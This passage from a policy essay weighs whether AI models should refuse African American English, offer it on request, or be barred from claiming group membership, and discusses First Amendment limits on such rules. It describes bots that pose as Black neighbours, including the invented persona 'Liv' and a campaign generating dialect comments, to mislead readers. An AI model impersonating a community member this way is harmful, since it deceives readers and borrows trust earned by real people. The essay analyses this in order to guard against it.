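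The answers are firmer evidence that people want control than that they want AAE in some contexts, although Sandoval and colleagues read them as a clear wish for AAE. A person with no interest in a chatbot that writes AAE could still ask for a switch, because one they never used would not inconvenience them. Many of the AAE speakers who preferred Basoah and colleagues' standard agent might well have asked for one too.

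The sample was also unrepresentative in ways that may matter. Sandoval and colleagues recruited online, 81 of the 104 participants had attended college, and about half had grown up in the South. People who had to use standard English to get through college and into work may see it as the natural choice for a professional tool. No question mentioned a machine that claims to be Black, so the results are relevant to assistants that are open about being machines but offer little evidence about machines that pose as neighbours.

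### Refusing dialect, offering it, or barring the claim

A developer has three main options, and the simplest is to have the model decline to write in AAE. This would prevent the respellings that readers took for mockery and the stock hardships the model added when writing in the dialect. It would do very little against deception, because the operator of the fake neighbour could switch to a small open-weight model, or have the neighbour claim to be Black while writing in standard English, as many Black Americans do.

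Refusing would hurt people with honest reasons to ask, such as a novelist or an AAE speaker who wants a text message to her sister to sound like her. The objection from linguistic equality is strongest here, because nobody proposes that a model refuse to write Australian English or imitate a Yorkshire farmer. If models refused only AAE, its speakers would hear again what schools have told them for generations, that their English is unfit for serious tools. Supporters of refusal can reply that Australians don't have to contend with a history of minstrel shows, and that models attach worse stereotypes to AAE than to other varieties. Those are good reasons to test a model's AAE with its speakers before offering it, but weak reasons to withhold good AAE from a speaker who asks.

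Letting users choose the dialect fits the survey best. It still raises an equality objection, because standard English remains the default and speakers of African American English (AAE) have to ask for theirs. With a saved setting, they would have to ask only once. Automatic detection would remove the need to ask, but the program would have to guess who speaks AAE from a few lines of text, with errors like those in detecting machine writing. An AAE speaker who writes to her bank in standard English has usually chosen to do so.

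Letting users choose the dialect a model writes in doesn't protect readers who aren't the user. When a campaign asks a model for 500 comments in African American English, the campaign is the user, and the residents who read the comments never chose the dialect. A developer who relies on choice to protect people needs to know whether the person requesting the dialect will also be the one reading it, and often can't tell when the text is copied and posted elsewhere.

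The third option bars only claims of group membership. The model could write AAE but could not say that it was Black, had grown up in Detroit or belonged to a local church, unless the user had asked for a story or role-play. The request would have to come from the user, because if a company could start the fiction by putting a persona on a profile, Liv's biography would be allowed.

This rule would not burden AAE speakers, since it does not depend on grammar. A developer could also easily test a model's compliance by asking about its family in a thousand conversations, in several dialects, and counting how often it invents relatives.

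This option is weak against implied membership. A bot can write "they never fixed *our* streetlights" in fluent AAE and leave readers to infer that it belongs to the group. The FTC's wording, "directly or by implication", shows that a rule can cover hints. But if dialect alone counts as a hint, every sentence of machine-written AAE breaks the rule, which is the first option again. A workable rule would cover statements that place the speaker in the group, such as "our streetlights", but not dialect features such as habitual *be*. Unlabelled accounts that use dialect without such statements would be left to disclosure laws.

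The second and third options are compatible. Together they would treat the two opening examples correctly, allowing the assistant to answer in AAE but not allowing the other system to present itself as a neighbour.

### Free speech

Turning the third option into American law would be harder than adopting it as company policy, because the First Amendment protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. A false claim to be Black resembles a false claim to a medal, since both borrow respect that other people earned or made sacrifices for. A bot's operator has free-speech rights and could argue that the First Amendment also protects the bot's invented biography.

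Congress answered the ruling in 2013 with a narrower law that punishes people who lie about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit. A law on machines could likewise forbid automated accounts from claiming to belong to a group in order to obtain a payment. It is less certain that a law could forbid such claims when they are used to influence votes. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court accepted that states may ban messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. It did not say that states may also ban the opinion that voting is pointless, and a government with the power to punish that opinion could easily use that power against real Black activists who are disillusioned with both parties.

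Disclosure laws also face the objection that the Court has protected anonymous political writing. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A bot label reveals much less than a signature, because readers learn that no person wrote the message but not who the operator is. The label does more harm to people who use a model to polish their own opinions, because readers may dismiss them as bots. A law can avoid this by covering only accounts that post without a person's involvement, as California's does, but it then also exempts operators who paste in each comment by hand.

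The First Amendment restrains governments but not companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta could forbid their models to claim a race, a faith or a home town outside a user's own fiction without waiting for a legislature or fearing a court. Such a rule would have changed Liv completely. It would not cover a fake neighbour that runs on an open-weight model, where only the company hosting the page could act.
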